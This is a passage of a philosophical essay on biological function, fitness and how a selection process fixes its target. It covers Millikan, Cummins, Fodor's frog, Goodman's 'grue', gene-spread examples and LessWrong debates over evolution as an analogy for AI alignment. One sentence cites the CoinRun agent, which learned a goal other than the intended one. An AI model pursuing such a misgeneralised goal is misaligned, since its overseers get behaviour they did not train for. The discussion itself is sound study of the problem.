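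The argument depends on the third step, which classifies the organ by its descent and not by its performance. Paul Davies objected that theories of this kind identify traits by what they do, so an organ that cannot pump would not count as a heart in the first place. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replied that structure also helps to make something a heart. That seems right, since surgeons easily recognise a heart with a hole in it.

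Sperm are a more extreme example. A man releases tens or hundreds of millions of them at a time, and usually they all die without fertilising an egg. But every man alive descends from men who had a sperm that did fertilise one, and those rare successes, not the failures, explain why men still produce cells with tails that swim. Fertilising an egg is therefore the function of every sperm, including the millions that never get near one. An effect can be a trait's function even if it is rare, as long as it explains why the trait persists.

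The etiological theory gives a standard that an individual organ can fail to meet, and nobody can adjust that standard to suit the organ's behaviour. An organ misses its target when it fails to do what got earlier copies selected. But someone can still retrofit the history. Feathers may first have spread because they attracted mates, later because they kept animals warm, and later still because they helped them fly. Someone who wants a particular bird's feathers to count as a success can choose whichever period suits. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection counts, which at least fixes the choice in advance, but critics doubt that it removes the vagueness.

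A more recent objection is that many traits have no simple selection history. Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that the benefit of a trait often depends on how common it is, so a trait can help its bearers while it is rare and harm them once it has spread. It is then hard to identify one effect as the reason the trait is there. Samir Okasha answered that the problem is less serious if populations usually settle into a stable balance. Justin Garson added that an explanation may cite a recent or partial contribution without being complete. Given these replies, the theory still works for many traits, but how many is an empirical question.

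### Functions without a history

The English physician William Harvey wrote in 1628, without knowing about natural selection, that the chief function of the heart was to pump blood. Critics of the etiological theory conclude that "function" can't mean "what selection kept it for". Millikan replied that she was defining a theoretical term, not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word, and that theorists often discover what something is long after people have named it.

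In 1975, Robert Cummins offered a rival account of function that doesn't rely on history. He starts with something a whole system can do and explains it by what each part contributes. For example, an animal can deliver oxygen to its tissues. Its heart contributes by pumping blood, and the heart's valves contribute to the pumping. These contributions are the parts' functions. The same method works for a car's pistons and for fossils, whose selection history usually can't be determined.

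On Cummins's account, nothing malfunctions. If a heart has a hole in it and circulates too little blood to keep the animal alive, Cummins would say that it lacks the function of doing so, and he accepted this consequence. The account also allows a part to have the function of contributing to disease or death, because these are outcomes of the system too. Somebody has to choose which capacity to explain, and an investigator who chooses after seeing what the system does can always find one that it has. This is harmless for a biologist who wants to know how a heart works, but it makes the account useless for setting a search's target, because it doesn't allow for the search to miss.

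Other philosophers used a thought experiment to defend Cummins's view that functions do not depend on history. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, has a heart that pumps as well as Davidson's. But no ancestor of that heart ever pumped anything, so on the etiological theory it has no function, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. Many people find this incredible, but Millikan accepts it.

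Whoever is right about functions in general, the Swampman example does little to weaken the case for using history to fix a search's target. Swampman is not the outcome of a search, because nothing generated a range of candidates and kept him, so there is no target for him to meet or miss. On Cummins's account we can still explain how his heart keeps him alive, and on Millikan's we can explain why it would be wrong to say that the lightning succeeded by producing him.

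New traits that arise within a lifetime are a more realistic difficulty. The immune system can make an antibody against a virus that none of the animal's ancestors ever met, so no earlier copy of that antibody was selected for fighting the virus. Millikan answered that such a thing can derive its function from the function of whatever produced it. Garson argued that selection can also take place within a single body, if some items last longer there than others because of what they do. An immune system makes a huge variety of antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit the virus, so it is itself a search process. On Garson's view, an antibody can get its function from a search that took only a few days.

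### The tautology problem

A circularity very like retrofitting has troubled evolutionary theory since Herbert Spencer summed up the theory as "the survival of the fittest". If the fittest organisms are by definition those that reproduced most, then selection cannot fail to favour them. This is the zero-miss construction, with the winners' success as the target.

One reply is that a definition can't make a whole theory empty. Kimbrough (1980) grants in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* that one part of the theory is true by definition: selection will change a population unless something else cancels its effects. But it is not true by definition that selection has often occurred, or that it produced most species. Sober adds that "every common trait is there because it was the fittest available" is not a tautology either, because it is false, since some traits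 become common by luck.

That defends the theory of evolution, but it does not help someone who wants to say that a particular population failed to favour its fittest members. That claim requires fitness to be something other than the result. Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) therefore argued that fitness is a propensity, a disposition to survive and reproduce that an organism has before anyone counts its offspring. Sober compares it with solubility, which a sugar cube has even if nobody ever puts it in water.

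*Much Ado About 'N'othing*, a paper due to appear in *The Journal of Philosophy*, shows how to put a number on the disposition. Suppose a wildebeest has a 0.3 chance of leaving no offspring, a 0.2 chance of leaving one, a 0.3 chance of leaving two and a 0.2 chance of leaving three. Its fitness is the average over these possibilities:

(0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4.

A second wildebeest that is certain to leave exactly one calf is less fit than the first, at 1 against 1.4, but three times in ten it will leave more descendants. The propensity view lets us say that the fitter animal did worse in those cases. If fitness were just the number of offspring, we would have to say that the second animal had been fitter all along.

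Identical twins are another example. If lightning kills one twin before it has any young, counting offspring makes the survivor fitter, even though the two may have had the same bodies and habits. If fitness is a propensity to have offspring, the twins were equally fit. Biologists also need this distinction for genetic drift, the change in a population that comes from chance alone. Two equally fit genes can rise and fall in frequency until one disappears.

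A disposition is of little use as a standard unless there is evidence for it besides the final count. We can often tell from a substance's chemistry that it is soluble, without wetting it, and a zoologist who knows that lions hunt zebras has good reason to think that a fast zebra is fitter than a slow one. Counts of offspring are also evidence of fitness, as long as nobody treats them as its definition.

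### Criticism of the propensity reply

Sober thinks it is true but "rather unilluminating" to call fitness a propensity, because nobody can say what a propensity is without circularity. He thinks we should accept this, as we do with other theoretical terms that we can test but not define by observation.

A more technical criticism goes back to the biologist John Gillespie, who argued in the 1970s that the average number of offspring does not determine which type will prosper. Suppose every organism of type A has two offspring. In each generation, organisms of type B either all have one or all have three, with equal probability. Both types average two offspring, but starting from one organism, type A reaches 1,024 after ten generations. A typical run for type B, with three offspring in five generations and one in the other five, reaches only 243. Brandon responded in 1990 by subtracting something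 for variance, the spread of possible outcomes, though he never said exactly how much.

Gillespie's other, stranger result was that if each organism's luck is independent of the others', its fitness is the average minus the variance divided by the size of the population. With an average of 2 and a variance of 1, an organism has a fitness of 1.9 in a population of ten and 1.999 in a population of a thousand. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* compares this with a vase whose fragility depends on how many other vases are in the city. Results like this encouraged statisticalism, the view that fitness summarizes what happens in a population and doesn't cause any of it. Matthen and Ariew (2002), who helped found statisticalism, separate "vernacular" fitness, the everyday idea that some organisms are better equipped to compete, from the "predictive" fitness that appears in equations.

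*Much Ado About 'N'othing* argues that the whole worry rests on a mathematical mistake. Type B's numbers grow by repeated multiplication, so the right average is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For 1 and 3 this is about 1.73, so B was less fit than A. If B's organisms instead have one or four offspring, the geometric mean is 2, and the alternating run reaches 1,024, the same as type A. According to the paper, the dependence on population size comes from measuring shares instead of growth. Losing some offspring lowers a type's share of the population by more than gaining as many would raise it, just as the second drop of ink in a glass of water doubles the amount of ink but the hundredth adds only about 1 per cent.

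This is convincing if fitness is a tendency to grow in numbers. If it is a tendency to gain a larger share, the puzzle partly remains, because a type with variable luck does lose share on average in a small population. But both measures depend on probabilities that exist before the count, so we can't define the winners as the fittest under either one.

Statisticalism is the greater threat, because it treats overall fitness as only a summary of how well organisms of a kind tend to do, and a summary can't cause candidates to be kept. But even if the statisticalists are right about overall fitness, there can still be selection for speed, since running speed can save a zebra. Sober never thought overall fitness was the cause. According to Luque, he treats it like a person's life expectancy, which sums up many possible causes of death without being one of them.

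### Criteria and goals

A process can select for something without having it as a goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha reviews attempts to say what makes a process goal-directed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel emphasised two marks, plasticity and persistence. A plastic process can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and a persistent one corrects for disturbances. The human body's control of the water in its blood has both. After a salty meal or a long drink, different adjustments bring the level back to about 90 per cent.

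Sober's toy has neither. If someone plugs the holes in the bottom disc, the small balls just sit on top of it, and nothing in the toy looks for another way down. A child who wanted the small balls would take off the lid. Okasha holds that evolution as a whole is not goal-directed either, although the organisms that it produces can behave in goal-directed ways. (He also doubts that goal-directedness is as objective a property as Nagel assumed.)

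Even within one animal, the criterion for selection can differ from the goal the animal pursues. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water every day. Experiments with artificial light show that they respond to brightness, so Wright took their goal to be a constant level of light. Okasha thinks their ancestors more likely gained an advantage from something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators, than from constant light itself. If so, the criterion was avoiding predators, but the goal the plankton pursue is a level of light.

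A search needs only a selection criterion, not a goal, to miss its target. The criterion is the property that caused the search to keep some candidates, and it is enough to score the available outcomes. We still have to work out which outcomes were available, and the criterion doesn't determine whether a miss is bad. When the 5-millimetre ball sticks near the top of the cylinder, the toy has missed by 3 millimetres, even though it had no goal and the miss isn't bad for it. The claim that evolution was trying to produce a certain kind of creature does require a goal, and someone who makes it would have to show that selection takes a different route when something blocks the first.

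## How exactly does selection pick out one target?

A selection criterion can serve as a target only if there is a fact about which property it was. Philosophers have argued about this for more than thirty years, usually with the example of a frog. The leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. Its eyesight is too poor to tell a fly from a bee or a pellet, as Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains. The method works because most of the small dark things that moved past the frog's ancestors were flies. (Real frogs eat other animals too, but philosophers usually pretend that they eat only flies.)

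Selection might have favoured this mechanism for catching flies, for catching food, or for snapping at small, dark, moving things, and what counts as a mistake depends on which of these it was.

| What the frog does | Target: flies | Target: food | Target: small, dark, moving things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snaps at a passing fly | hit | hit | hit |
| Snaps at a passing pellet | miss | miss | hit |
| Snaps at a small, edible beetle | miss | hit | hit |
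| Ignores a fly that is sitting still | miss | miss | hit |

An experimenter who flicks a pellet past a frog and sees the frog swallow it does not yet know whether the frog has made a mistake. Even if the target is any small, dark dot, a frog can make mistakes. Frogs with a certain kind of brain damage snap at the experimenter's hand and at their own legs.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor used the frog in *A Theory of Content* (1990) to attack teleological theories of content, which try to derive what an animal's mental states are about from what selection favoured them for. He assumed, unrealistically, that in the frog's habitat all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies then helped frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because these were the same snaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological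 Theories of Mental Content* explains that we can therefore describe the mechanism's function either way, so whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on which description we choose, which is the retrofitting objection applied to a single reflex.

Twenty years later, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini turned the argument against the theory of natural selection itself, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Their version relies on a technical term. Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) defines an intensional context as one in which we can't safely swap expressions that apply to the same things. "The breeder wants calm dogs" is an example. It may be true while "the breeder wants brown dogs" is false, even if the calm dogs are exactly the brown ones. The argument then goes as follows:

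1. "Selection for" is intensional too. There can be selection for one trait and not for another that exactly the same organisms have.
2. Something must therefore distinguish the two traits. It could be a mind, like the breeder's, or a law of nature about which trait would spread if they came apart.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on too many details of the organism and its surroundings.
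5. So the theory of natural selection cannot say which of two coextensive traits selection was for.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that one trait causes reproductive success and the other merely accompanies it. They called denying this preposterous, and agreed that scientists can often find the cause by experiment. But they objected that natural selection can't run experiments. In their words, all it can do is "recognize correlations between phenotypic traits and fitness", and coextensive traits correlate with fitness equally well.

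Sober replied that this concedes everything a biologist needs. "Selection for" is a causal notion, so if there is a fact about which trait caused the success, there is a fact about which trait selection was for. Nothing in nature has to recognise the difference, as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's own example of whisky on ice shows. If a man has never had whisky without ice, or ice without whisky, it is still the whisky that made him drunk, and his body didn't have to test the two separately for that to be true. Several reviewers, including Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, thought that the argument, if it worked, would abolish the distinction between cause and correlation throughout science. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that this misread them, but it is hard to see how they could accept the distinction for whisky and reject it for hearts.

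They replied to Sober that if "selection for a trait" just means that the trait causes reproductive success, then the theory says only that a trait causes reproductive success because it causes reproductive success. But this substitutes the definition in the wrong place. Selection for pumping explains why animals have hearts today, and "because pumping helped their ancestors reproduce" is not a circular answer, since it could have been false.

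The argument about laws is more evenly balanced. Sober gave Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of sex ratios as an example of a generalisation about selection. Suppose a generation has 100 males and 50 females, who mate at random and produce 150 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average 1.5 young and females average 3. A parent that produces only daughters can expect twice as many grandchildren per child as one that produces only sons, so if daughters and sons take the same resources to raise, there is selection for producing daughters. This holds for any such population, including ones that never existed. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that a general law of trait evolution would need a separate entry for every kind of creature in every kind of environment, and that more than ten thousand species live in Central Park alone.

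They are probably right that no single law covers every adaptation, but step 2 doesn't need one. They accept, without a law about mud and battles, that rain stopped the French cavalry at Waterloo. They also accept that polar bears are white partly because whiteness hides them in the snow. That claim already picks out the property that made the difference, which would be enough to identify a selection criterion for the bears' fur.

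One of their objections does show a limit to what causal facts can determine. They pointed out that nothing in Sober's sorting toy makes the small balls the target. Someone sieving flour wants the small particles, while someone panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agreed that somebody has to decide which end of the cylinder counts as success. He thought that natural selection leaves no such choice, since it favours traits that improve survival and reproduction, never traits that reduce them.

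Fodor also raised the case of properties that cannot occur separately. Every creature with a heart has a kidney, he supposed, as a matter of natural law, and every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles as a matter of logic. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that properties with different causal powers, such as having a heart and having a kidney, can play different parts in a history of selection even if they always occur together, and that properties with the same causal powers are arguably one property under two names. The second case is harmless for a search's target anyway. A search for three-sided figures and a search for three-angled ones would score every possible outcome alike, so whether the search succeeded could not depend on which of the two it was.

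### When several causes lie on one chain

The frog case is harder than the heart case, because a heart's thump does nothing for the animal, whereas being a small dark dot and being food both helped to spread the frog's reflex. The philosopher Karen Neander made the point with an imaginary herd of antelopes. A gene changes the shape of their haemoglobin, so their blood takes up more oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture, stay healthier and leave more young. Each of these effects contributed to the spread of the gene. "Selection for" rules out mere accompaniments, but it doesn't single out one link in a chain of causes. The difficulty would remain even without Fodor's assumption that flies and dark dots always go together.

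Neander solves the frog case by asking what the frog's visual system can detect. Selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. Frogs' eyes respond to small, dark, moving things, and have never responded to nutritional value or to whether an insect belongs to the order of flies. The frog's visual signal therefore represents small, dark, moving things, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly.

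This reasoning might also imply that the signal represents a pattern of light, because the eye responds to the object only by responding to the light it reflects. Neander answers that the frog responded to the object by means of responding to the light, and not the other way round, so the signal represents the object.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover, and the slap helps them only if there is danger. So the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. In the frog, the user is the system that catches prey, which helped frogs survive only when the tongue landed on food. The signal therefore represents food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

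Critics object that food was only one of the conditions that had to hold. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, the fly had to be free of disease, and no crow could be nearby to eat the frog. They ask whether the signal therefore meant "healthy fly with no crow about". Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity, since she counts only conditions that vary along with the signal. The fly's health and the crow's absence are harder for her to exclude, because they do vary. Neander avoids this problem, since frogs were never sensitive to infections in flies.

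Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how the two accounts differ. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. The kimu's new signal means roughly "fewer snorf this way" on Millikan's theory and "red" on Neander's. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it. Millikan's theory implies that they would be mistaken about the snorf, and she accepts this even though they may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one.

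Pietroski's objection is a good one if the question is what the kimu perceive or want. It does not cast doubt on what made the mutation spread, because everyone in the dispute agrees that it spread by keeping kimu away from snorf. They also agree about the frog's history: dots set off snaps, which brought in food, which led to more frogs. They disagree about which part of that history gives the signal its meaning.

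The choice of target often depends on what we want to explain. In *Darwin and Disjunction* (1992), Lawrence Shapiro argues that a trait looks like a solution to a problem of survival only under some descriptions, and that foraging theory, the study of how animals find food, could not generalise without those descriptions. That favours "food", since frogs and finches both look for food but only frogs hunt by detecting dots. Neander wants to explain how the frog's visual system works, and "dots" gives her a better explanation of that.

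Another popular argument relies on what would have happened if the properties had not occurred together. If the dark dots had been pellets, the frog's reflex would never have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. So, on this argument, the target was flies. But by the same reasoning, if flies had not been nutritious, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was. Goode and Griffiths pointed out that if food had not increased fitness, frogs would likewise have evolved to catch whatever did. This reasoning implies that every signal in every animal represents "a fitness-enhancing thing", which is absurd. Artiga thinks that both the argument and Goode and Griffiths' diagnosis of its error misuse Sober's distinction.

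The dispute is still open. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because the existence of flies explains why darkness, smallness and nutrition so often occur together. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the frog's case undecided, and Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness. David Papineau once held that simple creatures' signals have no determinate meaning, but later gave up that view. Artiga complained in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020) that thirty years of work had not dealt satisfactorily with some of the most important objections.

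Selection need not pick out a single target, provided that people say which link in the chain they are judging. When a frog swallows a pellet, its eye has detected just the sort of thing that ancestral eyes detected, but its tongue has brought in nothing it can digest. The history of selection supports both standards. It does not support a standard of snapping only at insects that weigh an even number of milligrams, because that never made any difference to a frog. People would still be retrofitting the target if they judged the eye when they wanted a success and the tongue when they wanted a failure.

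### Cases the search never met

Links that have always held together can separate in a new situation. Suppose that whatever nourished the frog's ancestors also helped them to breed, and that a new pesticide now leaves flies as nourishing as ever but makes the frogs that eat them sterile. A frog that catches one of these flies scores a hit by the standard of nourishment and a miss by the standard of reproduction. Both were causes in the past, and no past case shows which of them should prevail when they conflict. (The CoinRun agent, a program trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right, raises the same difficulty.)

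Even a single property can extend to new cases in more than one way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". With 2100 as the cut-off, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. These emeralds fit both the prediction that emeralds from a mine opened in 2100 will be green and the prediction that they will be grue, which would make them blue.

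Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about following rules. If you have never added numbers as large as 57, what in your past makes it true that you meant addition by "plus", rather than a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 for everything else?

The difficulty with "grue" also arises with ordinary rules. Suppose a fish farm has a machine that weighs two fish each year and sends one to the breeding pond. Its rule could be to pick the heavier fish or to pick the one closer to 10 kilograms.

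| Year | Weights (kg) | Heavier fish | Fish nearer to 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 and 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 and 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 and 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 and 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 and 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | 9 and 14 | 14 | 9 |

For ten years the two rules agree. Both are about weight, so repeating those years with painted fish, or with long thin fish and short fat ones, would not distinguish them. It would only confirm that the machine selects for weight and not for colour or length.

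Suppose that in year 4 somebody leaned on the scale and the machine kept the 4-kilogram fish. Under the first rule it missed by 2 kilograms, since it could have had a fish of 6. Under the second it also missed by 2, since it kept a fish 6 kilograms away from the ideal when it could have had one 4 kilograms away. We can therefore say that the machine missed, and by how much, without knowing which rule was the real one. In year 11 the size of the miss depends on the rule. If the machine keeps the 9-kilogram fish, it misses by 5 kilograms under the first rule and by nothing under the second. If it keeps the 14-kilogram fish, it misses by nothing under the first rule and by 3 kilograms under the second.

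So a miss within the range of cases on which a search has selected can be a fact about the process, but a miss outside it also requires a reason for extending the target in one way rather than another. Where the range ends is a matter of judgement. The two rules that anyone would seriously consider disagree about the 14-kilogram fish but agree about one of 5.5 kilograms, even though that fish would also be new to the machine and a critic could write a rule that treats it as an exception.

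Three obvious kinds of reason for choosing an extension are intention, simplicity and causal mechanism. If the farmer bought the machine to breed the biggest fish possible, her intention favours the first rule. Intention is the best reason when it covers the new case, but often it does not. She may never have imagined a 14-kilogram fish, and may not know whether she would want one that barely fitted in the pond. Her intention may also differ from what the machine was doing, and natural selection has no designer whose intention could be used.

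Simplicity favours "keep the heavier" too, because that rule needs no special number. This preference is sensible for making predictions, and nobody could learn from experience without some preference like it. But what counts as simple depends on the language. Goodman added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if somebody examines them before the cut-off and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Goodman advised preferring words that people have long used to make predictions. This explains why we choose "green", but it would be odd if the target of a search that ended before there were any speakers depended on which words speakers have used.

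The last option is to open the machine and see how it works. This is the most promising option because the same mechanism that chose the fish in the first ten years will choose in the eleventh. Suppose we find a spring scale that jams above 10 kilograms, and that when it jams the machine keeps the other fish. We then know that it will keep the 9-kilogram fish, but not whether it will be following the second rule or failing to follow the first because the spring is overloaded. To call the jam a breakdown, we need a standard for what the machine should have done, which is what we hoped to find by opening it. If we instead define its criterion as whatever it would do, it cannot miss in any new case, and its target again fits every result.

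Natural selection poses a further problem because the surroundings are part of the mechanism. If frogs were moved to a pond where most of the small, dark, moving things were pellets, selection might well favour frogs that could tell pellets from flies over many generations. That would show what selection favours in the new pond, but not that selection in the old pond had already determined what a frog should do about pellets.

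## Does natural selection have a target, and have humans missed it?

Natural selection has no designer and no written criterion, so any target it has must come from whatever makes some genes spread while others disappear. Cannell took the target to be roughly the number of copies of a gene. TekhneMakre took it to be the gene's share of the population. The two usually rise together, but TekhneMakre invented genes A and B to illustrate a case where they don't.

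### Gene A in numbers

Suppose a heritable variant, A, starts in 1 per cent of a population that would grow by 2 per cent per generation without it. Carriers of A leave 1.01 times as many offspring as non-carriers, but A also multiplies everyone's number of offspring by 1 − 0.05*p*, where *p* is the share of the population that carries it.

| Generation | Share carrying A | Offspring per 100 non-carriers | Offspring per 100 carriers | Offspring per 100 organisms |
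|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 101.9 | 103.0 | 102.0 |
| 231 | 9% | 101.5 | 102.5 | 101.6 |
| 462 | 50% | 99.4 | 100.4 | 99.9 |
| 693 | 91% | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| 924 | 99% | 97.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

The harm that A does still cancels out, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent each generation. Going from 1:99 to 99:1 is a 9,801-fold increase, which takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924 generations. Average output, which is proportional to (1 − 0.05*p*)(1 + 0.01*p*), falls throughout.

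Carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers in every row, but carriers in generation 924 leave fewer than non-carriers did in generation 0. If there is enough room, the population grows almost 600-fold by about generation 457, then shrinks to roughly half its original size by generation 924. Judged by population size, evolution would look successful at the halfway point and unsuccessful at the end, even though the same gene was spreading for the same reason throughout.

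Gene B does the reverse. Suppose its carriers leave 0.99 times as many offspring as non-carriers, but B also multiplies everyone's number of offspring by 1 + 0.05*q*, where *q* is the share of organisms that carry it. Even if B starts at 99 per cent, it falls to 1 per cent in about 914 generations, and the average organism then leaves nearly 4 per cent fewer offspring than before.

Real organisms do this too. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and have less energy left for fruit, so the average plant leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, gives an example from farming. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can end up with aggressive hens that make their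 neighbours lay less.

A reader of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objected that a gene drive, a stretch of DNA that reaches more than the usual half of its carrier's offspring, would get a perfect score on TekhneMakre's measure. TekhneMakre replied that, as he understood it, a lot of the DNA in many species behaves in a similar way. Another commenter agreed that gene drives have very high fitness, and added that the genes a drive leaves behind would gain by suppressing it, so organisms may well have evolved ways to do that. TekhneMakre kept his measure when it gave an answer his critics found absurd, which counts in his favour.

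### Selection between groups

Cannell replied that selection between groups works against genes like A. As evidence, he pointed to genomes' defences against retroviruses and transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves from place to place). He also described a species as a cluster of local populations that compete with one another and interbreed only to a limited extent.

This kind of selection can work. Suppose two isolated groups are the same size, with A at 99 per cent in the first and 1 per cent in the second. In the next generation, A's share rises within both groups. But the first group, which holds nearly all the copies of A, leaves about 4 per cent fewer offspring than the second, so A's share of the two groups combined falls from 50 to 49.0 per cent. If the animals then mix until both groups have the same share of carriers, the effect disappears and A starts to gain again.

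So the dispute depends on how ancestral populations were arranged. Another commenter conceded to TekhneMakre that more selection happens within species, but pointed out that some species have always left more descendant species than others, as the ancestor of all mammals did. For an organ as complicated as the brain, TekhneMakre's view that selection within the gene pool accounts for nearly all of its evolution is more plausible, because a mammal species typically lasts a million years or so, which allows tens of thousands of rounds of selection among its members for each round of selection among species.

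Selection between groups, like selection within them, depends on relative success rather than head count. In the example, A's share fell because its group grew more slowly than the other one. If both groups had left twice as many offspring, A's share would have fallen by exactly as much.

Selection between groups also does not reliably produce what a sympathetic observer would want for the group. It is a mistake to suppose that foxes evolve to breed less so as not to run out of prey. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on LessWrong, describes this mistake as choosing an outcome on aesthetic grounds and then looking for an evolutionary argument for it. According to *The Standard Analogy*, when experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of restraining their breeding.

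In *On the False Allure of Group Selection*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2023) asks anyone who proposes an adaptation to trace the chain of causes by which certain genes, through their effects on the organism and its surroundings, become more common in later generations. He thinks that most newer models of "group selection" meet this standard and do not need the label.

### Does the target keep changing?

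Kaj Sotala, who also writes on LessWrong, doubts that evolution selects for fitness of any kind. He imagines breeding moths and favouring light ones because he likes them. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a light variant of a gene, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. He breeds all 36 moths with two copies, 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none, which raises the light variant's share from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If each parent contributes 100 copies of the gene, each copy of the light variant leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark one leaves 32.5.

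The light variant is fitter, but Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness. He was breeding for lightness, and the two fitness figures only measure how strongly he selected for it. He argues that the equations are the same when birds do the selecting, and that what nature selects for keeps changing. In some bacteria, selection even runs in a cycle. Making a toxin and its antidote helps bacteria compete while their rivals lack the antidote. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and once none of them make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too. After the antidote disappears, the toxin becomes useful again.

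The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes the same point about dairy farmers. Nobody insists that they are "really" breeding cows for fitness rather than milk. If we describe nature in the same way, we should say it selected humans for mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease. People still do most of these things, so on this view evolution got roughly what it selected for.

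One of Sotala's readers compared evolution with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training stops working once every opponent can counter it, but the training rewards winning throughout. Sotala replied that a winning position in Go looks much the same from one game to the next, whereas selection favours the bacteria's toxin at one time and opposes it at another.

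A second reader raised the retrofitting objection, asking what could ever count against Sotala's account. If evolution selected people to have two eyes, the reader asked, what does it confirm that they have two eyes? Anyone who lists the traits that spread and then checks whether people have them will always find that they do. As the same reader suggested, Sotala's claim has content only if the traits are identified from ancestral conditions and then compared with how people behave in modern ones.

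### One standard for many traits

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, shows what a single standard can add when the favoured traits keep changing. The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined an organism's inclusive fitness by leaving out whatever the help or harm of others does to its number of offspring, and then adding the effects of its own behaviour on others' offspring, weighted by relatedness. A related condition, Hamilton's rule, is that selection makes a trait more common if

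*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the organism, *b* is the benefit to another and *r* is their relatedness. For full sisters *r* is usually ½, so an animal that gives up one offspring to help her sister has to bring her more than two.

Birch imagines a strategy that evolves in three stages. In the first, the mutations that spread help the animal itself. In the second, they make it help its relatives but leave it with fewer offspring of its own. In the third, they reduce that loss. The animal's own number of offspring therefore cannot be the standard of improvement at every stage, but every mutation that spreads raises inclusive fitness. This is a good answer to Sotala, because it allows the favoured traits to change while the reason selection favours them stays the same.

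The answer depends on two assumptions that critics rightly call unrealistic. The first is that an animal's offspring can be divided among the animals whose behaviour caused them, without counting any twice. The second is that the benefit of an action doesn't depend on the recipient's genes. Alarm calls violate the second assumption, because an animal that calls has already shown predators where it is and gains less from the calls of others. Birch replies that the error is negligible if evolution proceeds by tiny changes. If a mutation raises the chance of calling by 0.01, its main effects are proportional to 0.01, but the interaction between the caller's and recipient's genes is proportional to 0.01², or 0.0001.

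Researchers disagree about whether selection actually maximises inclusive fitness. Many of its defenders consider it the one thing that organisms should look designed to maximise, while Allen and colleagues, among its critics, deny that there is any universal design principle. Birch takes a middle position, accepting inclusive fitness as the criterion for improvement but arguing that changing surroundings, chance or awkward genetics can stall improvement or prevent it from starting.

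That is enough for a target, because we can use a standard of better and worse to score outcomes even if no population reaches the best one. The standard also comes from the causes that make genes spread, so it does not depend on how humans turned out.

### Which organism is winning?

In November 2024 a LessWrong user called tailcalled tried to infer evolution's target from its products, and got a different answer for each way of weighting them. The most numerous organism is reportedly *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny marine bacterium with about 10²⁸ individuals. Plants, probably trees, have the most mass, and algae and grasses have the most energy flowing through them.

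The post's author knew of no measure that put humans first but thought one probably existed. The zero-miss construction shows that one does. A commenter proposed counting all the energy that a species controls, including power stations and the fuel in cars, but admitted that this was a strange measure to apply to plants and bacteria. Another commenter compared the whole exercise to declaring one stream of a river delta the best at finding the sea.

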